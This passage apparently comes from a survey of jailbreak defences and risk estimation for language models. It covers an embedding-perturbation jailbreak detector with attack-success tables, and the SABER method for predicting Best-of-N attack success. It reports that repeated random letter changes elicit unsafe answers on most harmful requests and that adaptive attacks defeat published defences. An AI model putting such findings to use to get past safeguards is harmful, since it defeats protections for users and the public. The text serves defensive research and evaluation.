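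In their trials, very strong noise produced gibberish. At lower strengths, refusals and unchanged answers alternated irregularly, so no fixed strength works for every prompt and the detector has to search. It mainly perturbs the last token, which gave the best results, and searches in two stages:

1. Move the embedding in four steps towards each of a few "anchor" tokens, and check after each step whether the model refuses. The researchers found these anchors by looking at which tokens lay nearest to the embeddings that had triggered refusals in earlier trials.
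2. If no step triggers a refusal, try noise of random strength, and narrow the range whenever the model produces gibberish.

The detector flags the prompt as soon as the model refuses and accepts it if the search budget runs out first. A budget of 50 steps was enough to detect about 90% of jailbreaks.

Because of the anchors, this probe is only partly random. Finding them took about an hour on one graphics card for each of 30 attack prompts, although the anchors from one Qwen model also worked on a newer one. The researchers chose those prompts from the same five attacks they used to test the detector, so the detector is not fully attack-agnostic either.

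The table compares attack success rates on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. RESTA is similar to SmoothLLM but perturbs embeddings instead of characters. RS searches randomly for an attack string, I-FSJ puts made-up examples in the prompt, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines many strategies. The last column is a score for answers to ordinary instructions.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | RS | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | Ordinary answers |
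|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 69% | 89% | 95% | 75% | 61.5 |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 55% | 68% | 55% | 52% | 27.8 |
| RESTA | 2% | 30% | 44% | 35% | 44% | 50.3 |
| Embedding detector | 1% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 26% | 61.2 |

SmoothLLM again does well against nonsense strings and poorly against most other attacks. The embedding detector does better in every column and barely affects ordinary answers, because it either rejects a prompt or passes it on unchanged. Its weakest results are on AutoDAN-Turbo, where it detects 52% to 68% of successful prompts on three models. It flags at most 2% of the harmless prompts, but these all came from two sets of general instructions, so the rate could be higher for harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as medicines or computer security.

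The search takes only 3 to 18 steps on average for jailbreaks, depending on the model. A harmless prompt should never trigger a refusal, so the detector has to run every allowed step before accepting one. At 50 steps, that is more model runs than SmoothLLM needs with 20 copies, and the extra computation is spent on ordinary users' prompts.

The detector also needs access to the embeddings. For closed models, Lin and colleagues find the disturbance on an open model, convert the altered embeddings to the nearest words, and submit many reworded versions of the prompt. They flag the prompt if the closed model refuses any of them. This caught 56% to 71% of jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 76% to 83% on Gemini 2.5. Submitting many versions also gives harmless prompts more chances of a false alarm, and they report no false-alarm rate for this method.

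The SmoothLLM and embedding-detector papers report that their methods held up in their own adaptive tests. However, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper on defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, found that stronger adaptive attacks get past such defences, as happened with image detectors.

### Predicting failure over many attempts

A language model usually draws its answers at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. An attacker can automate thousands of attempts, while a tester can usually make far fewer for each request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SABER, which uses a few attempts to predict the share of harmful requests that would get an unsafe answer within N attempts.

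Suppose that a request has a chance θ of getting an unsafe answer on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. The value of θ differs between requests, and SABER assumes that it follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging over it gives the share of requests that survive all N attempts:

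$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The surviving share therefore shrinks as a power of N, at a rate set by α.

For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, each attempt has an average 9% chance of success. If every request had exactly that chance, almost none would fail 100 times in a row. Under the Beta distribution, about 26% fail 100 times in a row and about 11% fail 1,000 times in a row, because many requests have a chance close to zero.

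The tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version of SABER then scales up from the success rate observed after n attempts:

$$\text{ASR}_N = 1 - (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In the example, 74% of requests have failed after 100 attempts and 26% survive. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the surviving share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, so 10% or 11% of requests survive.

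A simpler method estimates θ for each request as the share of attempts that succeeded, then computes the chance of at least one success in N attempts. If none of 100 attempts succeeded, this method estimates that chance as zero for any N. But the true θ could still be as high as 3%, by the same reasoning as for images that show no errors under noise, and an attacker would then almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

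Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 results average 1.66. SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Its predictions were too low in 9 of the 12 combinations and too high in 2, so it tends to understate the risk.

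The error was still small with less data, at 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 2.9 points with 100 attempts on only 40 requests. Scaling up from an observed success rate also partly corrects for a poorly fitting Beta distribution.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. Using 200 attempts per request, it predicted that three of the combinations would reach a 95% success rate after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

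One of the three attacks only changes letters and capitals in the request at random, much like the noise in SmoothLLM. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded less often on the first attempt than a model trained to write attack strings, but it overtook that model by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model, according to one of the judges. So random noise, which can disable a fragile attack string, can also produce an unsafe answer to a plain harmful request over enough attempts. A test with one attempt per request would have wrongly ranked the random attack as the weaker of the two.

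Voting over noisy copies of a prompt protects well against repeated attempts if the copies fail independently. If each copy has a 3% chance of an unsafe answer, a majority of ten copies is unsafe about once in seven million votes. An attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about a 0.01% chance of success. Voting does not help with prompts that succeed on most copies.

α and β are fitted to one set of requests, one attack, one model and one judge, and Feng and colleagues caution that the predictions may change if the requests do. The judge matters more as the number of attempts grows. A judge that wrongly labels one safe answer in a thousand as unsafe will do so at least once in 1,000 attempts for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gives an unsafe answer. For random letter changes on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other.

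SABER predicts a rate for a whole set of requests, whereas *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each prompt, a lower limit on how many answers the model will generate before one is unsafe. Unsafe answers from a well-trained model can be so rare that none appears in any practical number of samples. The paper therefore uses survival analysis, a branch of statistics for estimating the time until an event when the event has not yet happened in many of the observed cases.
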